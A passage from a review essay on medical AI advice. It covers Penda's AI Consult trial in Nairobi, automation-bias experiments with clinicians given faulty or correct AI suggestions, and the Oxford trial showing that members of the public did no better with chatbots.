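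The trial therefore found no clear benefit to patients, but it was planned to detect a halving of treatment failure and could not reliably detect a much smaller benefit. The results are consistent with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Some officers in the comparison group had probably used AI Consult until the week before, and if they kept good habits from it, the trial would understate the tool's effect.

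A two-week outcome can also miss important benefits. A Nairobi clinical officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult had helped her catch a heart defect in an infant who would otherwise "have just gone home". Finding such a defect could matter greatly over the child's lifetime without changing how the child felt two weeks later.

Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed the records of 2,000 visits. For the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes, the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high with the tool. This supports the earlier study but has a similar weakness, because officers could copy AI Consult's suggestions into their notes. The trial found little change in the particular decisions it examined. Officers with and without the tool were about equally likely to use antibiotics correctly in patients with a fever, and to diagnose high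 blood pressure or malnutrition.

### Why the Nairobi warnings were easier to use

Both systems depend on information from clinicians, but this is less of a problem in Nairobi because AI Consult reviews decisions the clinician has just made. It needs the diagnosis or prescription first, and its warning is still in time if the patient hasn't left. The sepsis alarm is supposed to detect an illness before the doctor does, so data that reflect the doctor's suspicion arrive too late.

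The Nairobi warnings were also right far more often. In the randomized trial, the panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 49.4% of cases, mostly so in 42.4%, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 12% in Michigan, which counts patients who developed sepsis, because the panel judged only whether the advice was sound. AI Consult's warnings were also more likely to be right because the problem they addressed was more common. Reviewers found treatment errors in about half of Penda's visits, whereas sepsis occurred in about one in fifteen of the Michigan stays.

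Usefulness seems to matter more than the number of interruptions. Even at the end of the first study, clinicians with AI Consult got at least one red warning in about 35% of visits, compared with a sepsis alert in 18% of stays. They rated only one in eight responses, but approved of 94.5% of those. A few still complained of too many prompts, or of advice that kept changing. One reported getting red warnings for giving injections even after noting that the patient couldn't keep any medicine down.

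Grading helped by reserving the pop-up window for the most serious concerns. The sepsis model produced a score from 0 to 100, but at Michigan a score of 6 or more triggered an alert. AI Consult's colours matched the reviewing physicians' judgement fairly well for diagnosis and treatment:

| Colour of the last check | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% |
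| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 21% | 34% |

The colours were almost unrelated to the error rate in the choice of tests. A third of the visits with a green check on treatment still contained a treatment error, which someone who took the check as proof that the plan was right would miss.

Finally, Penda worked to get clinicians to use the tool, though its efforts had limits. The randomized trial added no new incentives. In the 1,000 visits with red alerts that the panel reviewed, officers followed the advice fully in 19.5%, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the officer's decision to follow it or not was unjustified in 71.6%. Many of those must be visits in which the officer followed only part of the advice, since visits in which the officer followed none of it were much rarer.

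## What clinicians do when the advice is wrong or absent

The records from Penda's clinics don't show whether AI Consult's green tick made anyone look less carefully for mistakes. Experiments can test this, because researchers decide in advance when the advice will be wrong and then compare what people do with good advice, bad advice or no advice.

### Prescribing with faulty warnings

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) tested 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degrees. Each student prescribed for nine fictional patients on a simulated hospital system, working from a short history and a list of three or eight medicines for each patient. Only one medicine on each list was dangerous for that patient, for example because it interacted with another drug. A pharmacist rated the danger as potentially lethal for one patient,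 serious for five and significant for three.

In three scenarios the warning software was off, and the students knew it. In another three it warned them only about the dangerous medicine. In the remaining three it warned them about a safe medicine but not the dangerous one. A student who saw a warning could remove the medicine, or type a reason and prescribe it anyway. Students could consult a standard drug reference throughout. The instructions said that the warnings were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that students should always double-check them against the reference.

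| Warning software | Missed the dangerous medicine | Refused the safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Correct warnings prevented most of the omission errors. But when the software failed to warn, students missed far more dangerous medicines than they did with no software. They had the same kind of history and the same drug reference in both situations, but when the software was off, they knew that nothing else was checking their work.

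The false warning may have added to the effect. A student who had just removed one medicine might have assumed that medicine was the problem and stopped looking. Lyell and colleagues always paired a missing warning with a false one, so their figures combine the effects of both.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a small eye-tracking study that separates them better. Ten NHS breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without software that marks suspicious areas. Of the cancers that the software failed to mark, the typical reader found 71% when working alone and 39% when using the software. The students' results look similar. They caught about half of the dangerous medicines with the software off and 22% when it failed to warn them. The breast readers' test set was chosen to include many software failures, so the study doesn't show how often screening programmes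 miss cancers this way.

Some students checked the warnings against the drug reference, and many of those who overrode a false warning wrote that the reference listed no such problem. Others overrode correct warnings, with reasons such as "patient usual dose", so students had trouble recognizing good advice as well as bad. Interruptions and longer lists of medicines made no clear difference to over-reliance. The short, uninterrupted scenarios may have been too hard to reveal a difference, since students without software missed 46% of the dangerous medicines even in those.

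### How often the software can be wrong

These results allow a rough estimate of how unreliable the software could become before students would do better without it. Let p be the share of cases in which the software is wrong. The percentage of dangerous medicines that students miss is then

8.3 × (1 − p) + 77.8 × p = 8.3 + 69.5p.

Without software, they miss 49.1% of errors. The miss rates with and without it are equal when 69.5p = 40.8, where p is the share of cases in which the software is wrong. On these figures, the software reduces missed errors unless it is wrong in more than about 59% of cases.

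The same calculation gives a very different break-even point for safe medicines. With the software, students wrongly refuse 5.3 + 59.0p per cent of them, compared with 7.4% without it. The software therefore stops helping when it gives false warnings about roughly 4% of safe medicines (2.1 ÷ 59.0). Students seldom refused a safe medicine on their own, so correct software could reduce these errors by only 2.1 percentage points, and a few false warnings were enough to cancel that gain.

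The 4% break-even point is also uncertain, because the difference between 7.4% and 5.3% was not statistically significant. If correct software doesn't really reduce refusals, the break-even point is zero and every false warning makes matters worse.

Which figure matters more depends on how much harm each mistake does. The combined break-even point is about 33% if missing a danger and refusing a safe medicine are equally bad, and about 54% if missing a danger is ten times as bad. Refusing a safe medicine can still hurt a patient, for instance one who needs a blood thinner.

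The calculation's most important assumption is that people behave the same way however often the software fails, and they almost certainly don't. In the experiment, the software was wrong in half of the scenarios where it was on, but the students used it for only one short session. Doctors who used a program that was wrong 59% of the time would soon stop trusting it, and would then follow fewer bad warnings and ignore more good ones. They would come to trust a program that failed once in a hundred cases. Lyell and colleagues cite earlier research in which highly accurate automation made people more likely to miss its failures, so each rare failure could do more harm than the students' results suggest. Neither 59% nor 4% is therefore a safe limit for a hospital to adopt.

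Another assumption is that every case contains one dangerous medicine, but most real prescriptions are safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 prescriptions are dangerous and the software misjudges 4% of each kind. It catches 48 of the 50 dangerous ones but also gives false warnings about 38 of the 950 safe ones. Although it judges 96% of prescriptions correctly, 38 of its 86 warnings, or about 44%, are false, and this is one way that alert fatigue begins.

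The sums also use "no software" as a fixed baseline, but a hospital that switches the program off may not return to that baseline if its staff have come to depend on it. Sánchez describes a study at four Polish centres that introduced software for spotting growths during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. In examinations done without the software, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, 28.4% of the time in the three months before it was introduced and 22.4% of the time in the three months after. Because this was a before-and-after comparison, Sánchez treats the result as only an early signal of lost skill.

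### Trained physicians and a faulty chatbot

Medical students might lack the knowledge to resist a bad warning. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 qualified physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

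Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions and ordinary medical references. Half of the physicians received the suggestions unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the suggestions for three of the six vignettes. Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from then scored the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

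Physicians given unaltered suggestions scored 84.9% on average, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a plausible range of 8.3 to 19.7. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered suggestions and 76.1% with the flawed set.

These averages cover all six vignettes, although only three contained errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the overall gap of 14 points means a gap of about 28 points on the three with errors. NEJM Clinician, which summarizes medical research for doctors, reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

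Every group had a chatbot, so a break-even calculation like the one for the prescribing software isn't possible. The physicians with flawed suggestions might have scored better or worse than 73.3% on their own. Half of the suggestions they could read were good and may have helped.

### Whether the source of the error matters

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that any inaccurate information would have a similar effect. On this view, the trial showed that doctors reach wrong conclusions from wrong information, not necessarily that they trust machines too much. The trial can't settle the question because no doctors received the same errors from a textbook or a colleague.

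*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier experiment that comes close to that comparison. In it, 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine reviewed eight chest X-rays. Each X-ray came with a short history and a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong for two of the eight. Human experts wrote all the advice, but half of the participants believed it came from an AI system and half believed it came from an experienced radiologist.

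Wrong advice reduced accuracy by a similar amount under either label, which supports the reply. The radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from AI, but their diagnoses depended on it just as much. Doctors' stated trust in AI may therefore be a poor guide to how much they rely on it.

The label sometimes matters. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reports a later experiment with the same materials, in which physicians were more accurate when they believed the advice came from AI. But the advice was correct, so the result doesn't show that an AI label makes errors more persuasive.

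The reply works less well for omission errors. Students whose prescribing software failed to warn them about a dangerous medicine missed it more often than students without software, although the software displayed no false statement about it. The breast-screening readers did the same with cancers that their software left unmarked. Even if a missing warning counts as inaccurate information, it misleads people only because they expect the system to warn them, and the term automation bias describes that expectation.

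Consulting a chatbot also differs in practice from consulting a colleague. Gaube and colleagues point out that doctors usually ask a colleague after they have looked at the case themselves. The two can also discuss how sure they are. A chatbot gives an answer about the particular patient within seconds, before the doctor has formed a view, and a flaw in it can affect every doctor who uses it. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are probably right that a wrong suggestion from a person can mislead as badly, which makes the finding less specific to AI but the advice no safer.

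### How experience changes the effect

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared 27 radiologists with different amounts of experience. They sorted 50 mammograms into the categories of a standard reporting scale, and each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

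| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years' practice, according to RSNA, the radiology society that published the study. They resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as beginners did, but still got more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions wrong.

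The three groups performed almost identically when the suggestions were correct, so a hospital that measured only average accuracy might not notice how heavily its junior staff relied on the software. If suggestions were wrong in one case in 20 and people behaved as they did in the experiment, beginners would be right in about 77% of cases and the most experienced in about 80%. Only about a third of that difference would come from the cases with wrong suggestions, so the hospital could not easily tell from the averages how badly beginners did in those cases.

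The radiologists saw a suggestion with every image, so some of the wrong readings might have occurred without one. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a study in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) on brain scans from 20 cases, once with AI and once without. In the cases where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of scans as unremarkable when they worked alone but only 23.3% with the AI. For moderately experienced readers the share fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63.3%. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so a larger group of very experienced readers might also be swayed.

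The X-ray experiment had similar results. Each physician saw only two cases with wrong advice, and Gaube and colleagues found that 41.7% of the internal and emergency physicians misdiagnosed both, compared with 27.5% of the radiologists. The non-radiologists got about 62% of these cases wrong overall. If each had had a 62% chance of error on each case, about 39% would have misdiagnosed both, which is close to the actual figure. Chance may therefore account for most of the apparent difference in how easily individual doctors are misled, and a hospital couldn't easily pick out those who need protection.

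In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 153 primary care physicians to name skin diseases from photographs. The physicians' accuracy did not fall when the AI explained a wrong suggestion, but it could not have fallen much, because without AI their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that medical students given the same task deferred to the AI's mistakes more than the physicians did, which is better evidence that experience helps clinicians resist bad advice.

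Less experienced doctors also benefit most when the advice is good. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a language model's list of possible diagnoses improved the accuracy of less experienced physicians but not that of specialists. Biased output greatly reduced the improvement. Reserving such tools for experts would avoid many bad decisions but would withhold the tools from the doctors they help most.

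### Training and reminders to check

The physicians in Qazi's study had been trained to evaluate a chatbot's answers, and the students in Lyell's study had been told to check every warning, but both groups still made errors. Because everyone in each study had received the training or the reminder, the results don't show whether people without it would have done even worse.

Lyell and colleagues report that several remedies for automation bias had little success in earlier research, including teaching people about the bias, letting them experience the automation's failures, and prompting them to verify its output. In some experiments, people looked at all the information they needed to spot the mistake without taking in what it meant, and still followed the advice.

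Some kinds of advice are also much harder to check than others. A radiologist can look at a spot that software marks on a scan, but checking a diagnosis proposed by a chatbot takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis alone. Sánchez suggests this may explain why AI has helped doctors more with finding things in images than with open-ended diagnosis, though no study in the review tested the idea.

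More specific reminders may work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi's group randomly assigned 72 physicians trained in AI to see ChatGPT-5.1's suggestions with or without two additions. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. The second was an accuracy rating for each suggestion, with a red, yellow or green light, averaged from the judgements of three language models from different families. As before, three of the six suggestions contained deliberate errors. Physicians who saw the additions scored 7.6 percentage points higher (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9).

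This is the most encouraging result for any remedy against flawed chatbot advice, but it is hard to say what produced it because the physicians received both additions together. The lights also indicated which suggestions were likely to be wrong, much as a second opinion would, so they did more than remind people to think.

The lights may have looked more reliable than they would be in a clinic, because the researchers inserted the errors themselves and the three rating models had no particular tendency to make the same ones. Different models may share real mistakes, especially if they all read the same incomplete notes. If nobody has recorded that a feverish patient lacks a spleen, three models could agree on flu and give it a green light.

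### Explanations

A doctor who can see the reasons for a wrong suggestion might find the flaw in them. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's single best diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

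Showing doctors the model's step-by-step reasoning raised their accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no AI. Showing a single diagnosis raised it by 5.0 points and showing a list of diagnoses by 2.5, but chance could explain either gain. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that showing the reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's mistakes.

Their figures for the model's mistakes are less convincing. When the model's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the single diagnosis, so the reasoning apparently made little difference to whether they rejected a bad answer. With the list of possible diagnoses, they gave the model's wrong first choice in 80.0% of such cases, even though a list is supposed to help doctors consider alternatives.

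The step-by-step version also gave the correct diagnosis more often, in 80% of the cases, compared with 75% for the single diagnosis and 65% for the first item on the list. Radiologists who saw the reasoning still did better when the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was correct. They had no significant advantage in the cases where all three versions were right or all three were wrong, but limiting the analysis to those cases removed many in which the advice could have made a difference. Part of the 12.2 points therefore probably came from better advice, and only part, if any, from the radiologists' ability to inspect the reasoning.

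Xu and colleagues found less benefit from explanations. The primary care physicians in their study improved most when they saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. Among members of the public, a language model's explanation increased both the gain from correct predictions and the loss from wrong ones, so it made people follow the AI more without helping them tell when it was wrong. Orson Xu, the study's lead author, explains in Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that a clinician compares an explanation with a diagnosis already in mind, while a non-expert may use it to form an opinion.

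That pattern may be fairly general. In the research that *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reviews, almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice but does not necessarily help them separate good advice from bad. An explanation seems most useful to someone who already knows enough to disagree with it.

### Recording one's own judgement first

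If doctors resist bad advice by comparing it with their own view, it makes sense for them to form that view before they see the advice. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared both orders with 70 American clinicians, nearly all specialists in internal medicine. Each had an hour to work through up to six vignettes with a specially instructed version of GPT-4. In one group, 27 clinicians saw the AI's analysis before they gave their own. In the other, 43 clinicians wrote down their answers first, then pasted them into the chat with the case and decided whether to revise them. In both groups, the system could also compare the two analyses, list where they agreed and disagreed, and critique each diagnosis.

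Clinicians who judged first scored 75% before they saw the AI's analysis and 82% afterwards. Those who saw the AI first scored 85%. The overall difference between the two groups could easily be chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, the clinicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

This result seems to count against judging first when the AI is mostly right, but it is much weaker evidence about which order protects people when the AI is wrong. The researchers planted no errors, and the AI alone scored 87%, well above the unaided clinicians. When advice is that good, people who rely on it heavily will usually do well.

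Studies that analyse right and wrong advice separately favour making a judgment before seeing the advice. Xu and colleagues found that when the AI was wrong, both physicians and members of the public did worse if they had seen its suggestion at the start. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, an experiment with trainee teachers, found that judging first helped mainly when the AI's recommendation was wrong.

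So whether clinicians should judge a case before seeing the advice depends on how often the advice is wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that judging first lowers accuracy by 3 points when the advice is right and raises it by 20 points when the advice is wrong. Judging first then improves average accuracy if the advice is wrong in more than 3 ÷ 23, or about 13%, of cases. It could be worthwhile at a much lower error rate if the AI's errors were unusually dangerous.

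Judging first doesn't stop people from changing a good answer to a bad one. In Everett's trial, clinicians who judged first improved their score for the diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases after seeing the AI's analysis, but lowered it in 12, about 8% of the total. Making them more stubborn would have prevented some of the 12 losses, but also some of the 52 gains. Too little trust is also a problem. Sánchez also reviews an earlier trial with the same vignettes, in which physicians with ordinary access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%.

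AI Consult in Nairobi already partly follows this order, because it comments on a diagnosis or prescription that the clinician has entered. But the clinician's answer can influence the AI. Everett and colleagues compared a sample of an AI's analyses with the clinicians' initial diagnoses. The AI's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases where the clinician had answered first, compared with 3% where the AI had. This happened even though they had instructed the model to disregard the clinician's answer when making its own analysis.

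A doctor who types in a mistaken diagnosis and asks for a second opinion may therefore get the same diagnosis back and take the agreement as confirmation. As a simple precaution, the software can withhold the doctor's diagnosis from the model until the model has produced its own. In an ordinary chat window, doctors would have to do this themselves by describing the findings and leaving out their own diagnosis.

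## The Oxford trial of chatbots with the public

Unlike clinicians, most people who ask a chatbot about their symptoms have no diagnosis in mind to check its answer against. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether chatbots help such people. They asked 1,298 adults in the UK to decide what to do about a medical problem described in writing, some with a chatbot and some without.

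### Ten cases and four groups

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions such as gallstones, pneumonia and a cold, and about subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. They revised each scenario until they agreed on the right level of care from five options: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the agreed answers, listed the conditions that might explain each case. A condition counted as relevant if any of the four listed it.

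Each scenario described a person's symptoms, everyday life and medical history. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* describes one about a young man with a severe headache after a night out and another about a new mother who was always exhausted and out of breath. The scenarios deliberately included irrelevant facts, so participants had to choose what to pass on.

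The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. One group used OpenAI's GPT-4o, one used Meta's Llama 3, and one used Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before answering. These participants didn't know which model they had, and could send it as many messages as they liked. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people meant a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's.

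Participants chose a level of care and named all the conditions they thought relevant. Each person answered for up to two scenarios, and each group gave 600 answers. Separately, the researchers gave each model the full text of each scenario 60 times and asked it the same two questions.

### The models alone and the people using them

The models alone named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but participants using the same models did so in less than 34.5%. The models chose the right level of care in 56.3% of cases, and participants using them did so in less than 44.2%.

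The control group named a relevant condition more often than the chatbot users did, with odds 1.76 times as high. It did so more than 40% of the time, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. The groups did not differ reliably in choosing the level of care. Participants overall chose the right level about 43% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the cases were.

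In an online summary of the trial, Bean and colleagues say that people are better off not using chatbots. The results support this for naming conditions but not for choosing care, which matters more to someone deciding whether to go to hospital. The control group's methods may not have helped much with that choice either. In *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians*, Levine and Mehrotra (2021) asked 5,000 US adults to judge written cases before and after an internet search. The participants' diagnoses improved slightly after the search, but their triage did not.

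The scoring may exaggerate the gap between 94.9% and 34.5%. An answer counted as correct if any condition it listed was relevant, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. A model that listed five or six would have had several more chances to be right. The level of care was a single choice, so the drop of at least 12 percentage points there is a fairer measure of how much accuracy fell when a person used the model, though it is much smaller.

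### Where the right answers were lost

The researchers also searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which makes it possible to divide the loss into two stages.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

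On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, 26 percentage points less often than when they had the whole scenario. Much of that drop probably occurred because participants left out facts. But fewer than 35% of participants' answers included a relevant condition. This second drop, of at least 34 points, was larger than the first and happened after the models had made a useful suggestion.

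Participants had trouble telling which suggestions were good. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were relevant, so their choices were only slightly better than picking from the model's suggestions at random. Some may have considered the right condition and rejected it. A general practitioner who co-authored the trial writes in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that other participants did not notice the right condition or had forgotten it by the time they answered.

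Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often, yet its users listed the fewest relevant conditions. The differences between models are small enough to be due to chance, but users don't necessarily give better answers when a model makes more correct suggestions.

Doctors and students in the clinical experiments often followed bad advice, while participants in the Oxford trial often failed to adopt good advice. Both errors may have the same cause, since a person who can't judge a suggestion may accept a wrong one or pass over a right one. Two participants seem to have judged the chatbot by its manner, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

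### What users left out and models didn't ask

Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario, to see what went wrong. In 16, the participant's first message gave only part of the information the model needed. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, either on their own or because the model asked. With only 30 conversations, the true share of incomplete first messages could be anywhere from about 36% to 70%.

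One participant with the gallstones scenario wrote about severe stomach pains lasting an hour, and the model suggested indigestion. The participant hadn't said where the pain was or how often it came, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. With those details, the model would probably have suggested gallstones. They are also among the first details that doctors using the Leeds forms had to ask for.

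The article attributes about half of the mistakes to "user error". That label seems too harsh, because the participants had no way of knowing which details the model needed. Andrew Bean, who led the study, told the newspaper that chatbots should ask follow-up questions as doctors do. *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots* compared written answers to patients' questions. Doctors often began with a series of questions, while the chatbots usually began with a ranked list of explanations and only occasionally added a question.

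Several participants narrowed the conversation by asking mostly yes-or-no questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. A model that answers only the question asked may never get to the real cause. One participant apparently held facts back on purpose, to check the model's suggestions against them later.

The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model gave a correct answer at first, then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more detail. In two others, it focused on a single term that was not central to the case, "pre-eclampsia" in one and "Saudi Arabia" in the other. One model gave a participant in the United Kingdom an incomplete American phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number. But some participants noticed that a conversation had gone wrong and redirected it.

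### Two descriptions of the same headache

Two participants given the subarachnoid haemorrhage scenario got opposite advice from GPT-4o. The first described a terrible headache, a neck too stiff to look down, and light hurting their eyes, but didn't mention how the headache had started.

GPT-4o replied that this might be a migraine or a tension headache. It suggested resting in a dark, quiet room, drinking fluids and taking a painkiller, and seeing a professional if the symptoms persisted or got worse. It didn't ask any questions. A participant who followed this advice would have chosen self-care, the least urgent of the five options, for a condition that needs emergency treatment.

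The second participant wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever" and repeated that it was sudden. They mentioned the stiff neck, sensitivity to light and trouble concentrating, then asked what they should do. GPT-4o told them to go to an emergency room or call the emergency services because the symptoms could mean meningitis or a brain haemorrhage. Someone who followed that advice would have chosen one of the two most urgent options.

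Bean told the newspaper that very small words make very big differences. But "suddenly" also adds clinical information, because a headache that comes on suddenly is more likely to be a haemorrhage than one that builds up over hours. The first participant had left out this red flag, and one question about how the headache began would probably have uncovered it, since the second participant found the answer in the same scenario.

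The model should still have treated the first message as potentially serious, because a stiff neck, a bad headache and sensitivity to light can be signs of meningitis even without a sudden start. It's also hard to know how much of the difference between the replies came from the wording. Language models can give different answers to the same message, and there was only one conversation of each kind, so chance may have played a part.

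### Writing to a chatbot instead of a doctor

People may also tell a chatbot less than they would tell a doctor. The University of Würzburg's *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (2026) describes an experiment in which 500 people wrote reports of an unusual headache or flu-like symptoms. Some believed a chatbot would read their report, and others believed a doctor would. Reports for the chatbot averaged 228.7 characters, compared with 255.6 for the doctor, and were less suitable for judging how urgent the case was. The same was true among participants who had the symptoms when they wrote.

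The difference in length is only about five words, but the two headache messages show that one word can matter. Moritz Reis and Wilfried Kunde, who led the study, think people may write less because they expect a machine to overlook what is particular about them. They also mention doubts about the technology and worries about privacy. The length of the reports can't show which of these possible explanations is right.

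A person may be more willing to raise an embarrassing subject with a chatbot and still describe it in less detail. That would reconcile this finding with the Pew survey, in which some people used chatbots for health information they were uncomfortable talking about.

Asking for the missing detail may not always work. In *Influences on trust in the use of AI-based triage*, an interview study in Swedish primary care, one professional said that some patients don't answer the software's questions properly if they think the questions are irrelevant. For example, a man with a fever might skip a question about past operations because he sees no connection between the fever and the surgery he had after an old car crash.

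### Why exams and simulated patients didn't predict the result

Companies often test medical chatbots on exam questions. The researchers took 236 questions about the ten scenarios' conditions from MedQA, a collection based on medical licensing exams, and gave them to the same three models. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the human pass mark. In all 30 combinations of model and scenario, the model's exam score was higher than its users' score for naming conditions, and in 26 it was higher than their score for choosing the level of care. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

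An exam question supplies the relevant facts and a short list of possible answers. The model doesn't have to find out that a headache began suddenly or make sure a worried reader notices the most important line of its reply. The failures in the trial happened at these two steps, so a high exam score could not have ruled them out.

Simulated patients seem more promising because they at least hold a conversation. The researchers had GPT-4o play the patient, gave it a scenario and told it that it had no medical knowledge. It then consulted one of the three models and answered the same questions as the human participants. The researchers repeated this ten times for each combination of model and scenario.

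These simulated patients chose the right level of care in 57.3% of conversations and named a relevant condition in 60.7%. Models given the full text named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time, so the simulation reproduced some of the loss that comes with conversation. But it poorly predicted which scenarios people would find hard. When simulated patients scored 10 points higher on a scenario, real participants scored only about 2 to 3 points higher on the level of care, and no higher on naming conditions.

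The simulated patients also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten chose the right level of care or all ten chose a wrong one. Real people given the same scenario wrote different messages, and some worked much better than others. Telling a model that it has no medical knowledge probably doesn't stop it from recognizing which symptoms matter, so it may pass on facts that a real person would omit.

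This is a reason for some caution about the early tests of PreA, the Chinese intake chatbot, in which its developers used simulated patients to compare versions. Simulations can still expose a chatbot that asks poor questions, but they are less useful for showing that it is safe with the public.

### Acting out a written case

The participants weren't ill. Ethan Goh, who leads a research network on medical AI at Stanford University, told the New York Times that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health. Someone with the worst headache of their life has a strong reason to describe it carefully and read the whole reply. The participants had no such reason and were paid £2.25 each. A real patient can also answer questions about details that a written case doesn't mention.

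In other ways the trial made the task easier than real life. Each participant had the symptoms and medical history in writing, while a real patient has to notice a symptom and remember an old operation. Participants also weren't frightened or in pain, as Bean and colleagues acknowledge. It isn't clear whether real patients would do better or worse, so the percentages are at best a rough guide to how often people using chatbots at home make the right choice.

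The comparison between the groups is more reliable than the percentages, because the control group acted out the same cases for the same pay. If low motivation were the whole explanation, the control group should have had as much trouble naming relevant conditions. But low motivation may hurt performance more with a chatbot than with a search engine, since a conversation depends more on what the person types.

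### Newer models

The trial ran from August to October 2024, and OpenAI has since retired the version of GPT-4o that the trial used. A company spokesperson told the New York Times that newer models answer health questions much better and are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. That figure comes from OpenAI's own data, and without the starting rate it doesn't show how often the newer models ask. Better medical knowledge would do little to help the models name conditions, because they already scored about 95% when tested without users. It could help more with choosing the level of care, which they got right only 56% of the time.

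In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on vague first messages. In July 2026 they gave four scripted cases to three models, one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each case opened with a short, often misspelled message and revealed more serious facts later. Eight of the 12 first replies included at least three questions relevant to urgency, but nine included home-care advice before the patient had answered anything.

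One patient wrote that they were throwing up and that it might be food poisoning. All three models replied with home-care advice and lists of warning signs, and none asked about long-term illnesses or regular medicines. The patient had diabetes and had skipped their insulin, which can lead to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood that also causes vomiting. The models were more careful when the first message sounded alarming. When another patient first wrote only that their chest hurt, all three began with emergency warnings and asked questions.

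Hua and colleagues point out that early advice isn't always unsafe. The models also corrected eight of nine dangerous plans once the patient had stated them. The test used only four cases, one run per model and no real patients, so it can't show whether people now make better decisions with chatbots than the Oxford participants did. It does show that in mid-2026 models could still give reassuring advice before they had the most important fact.

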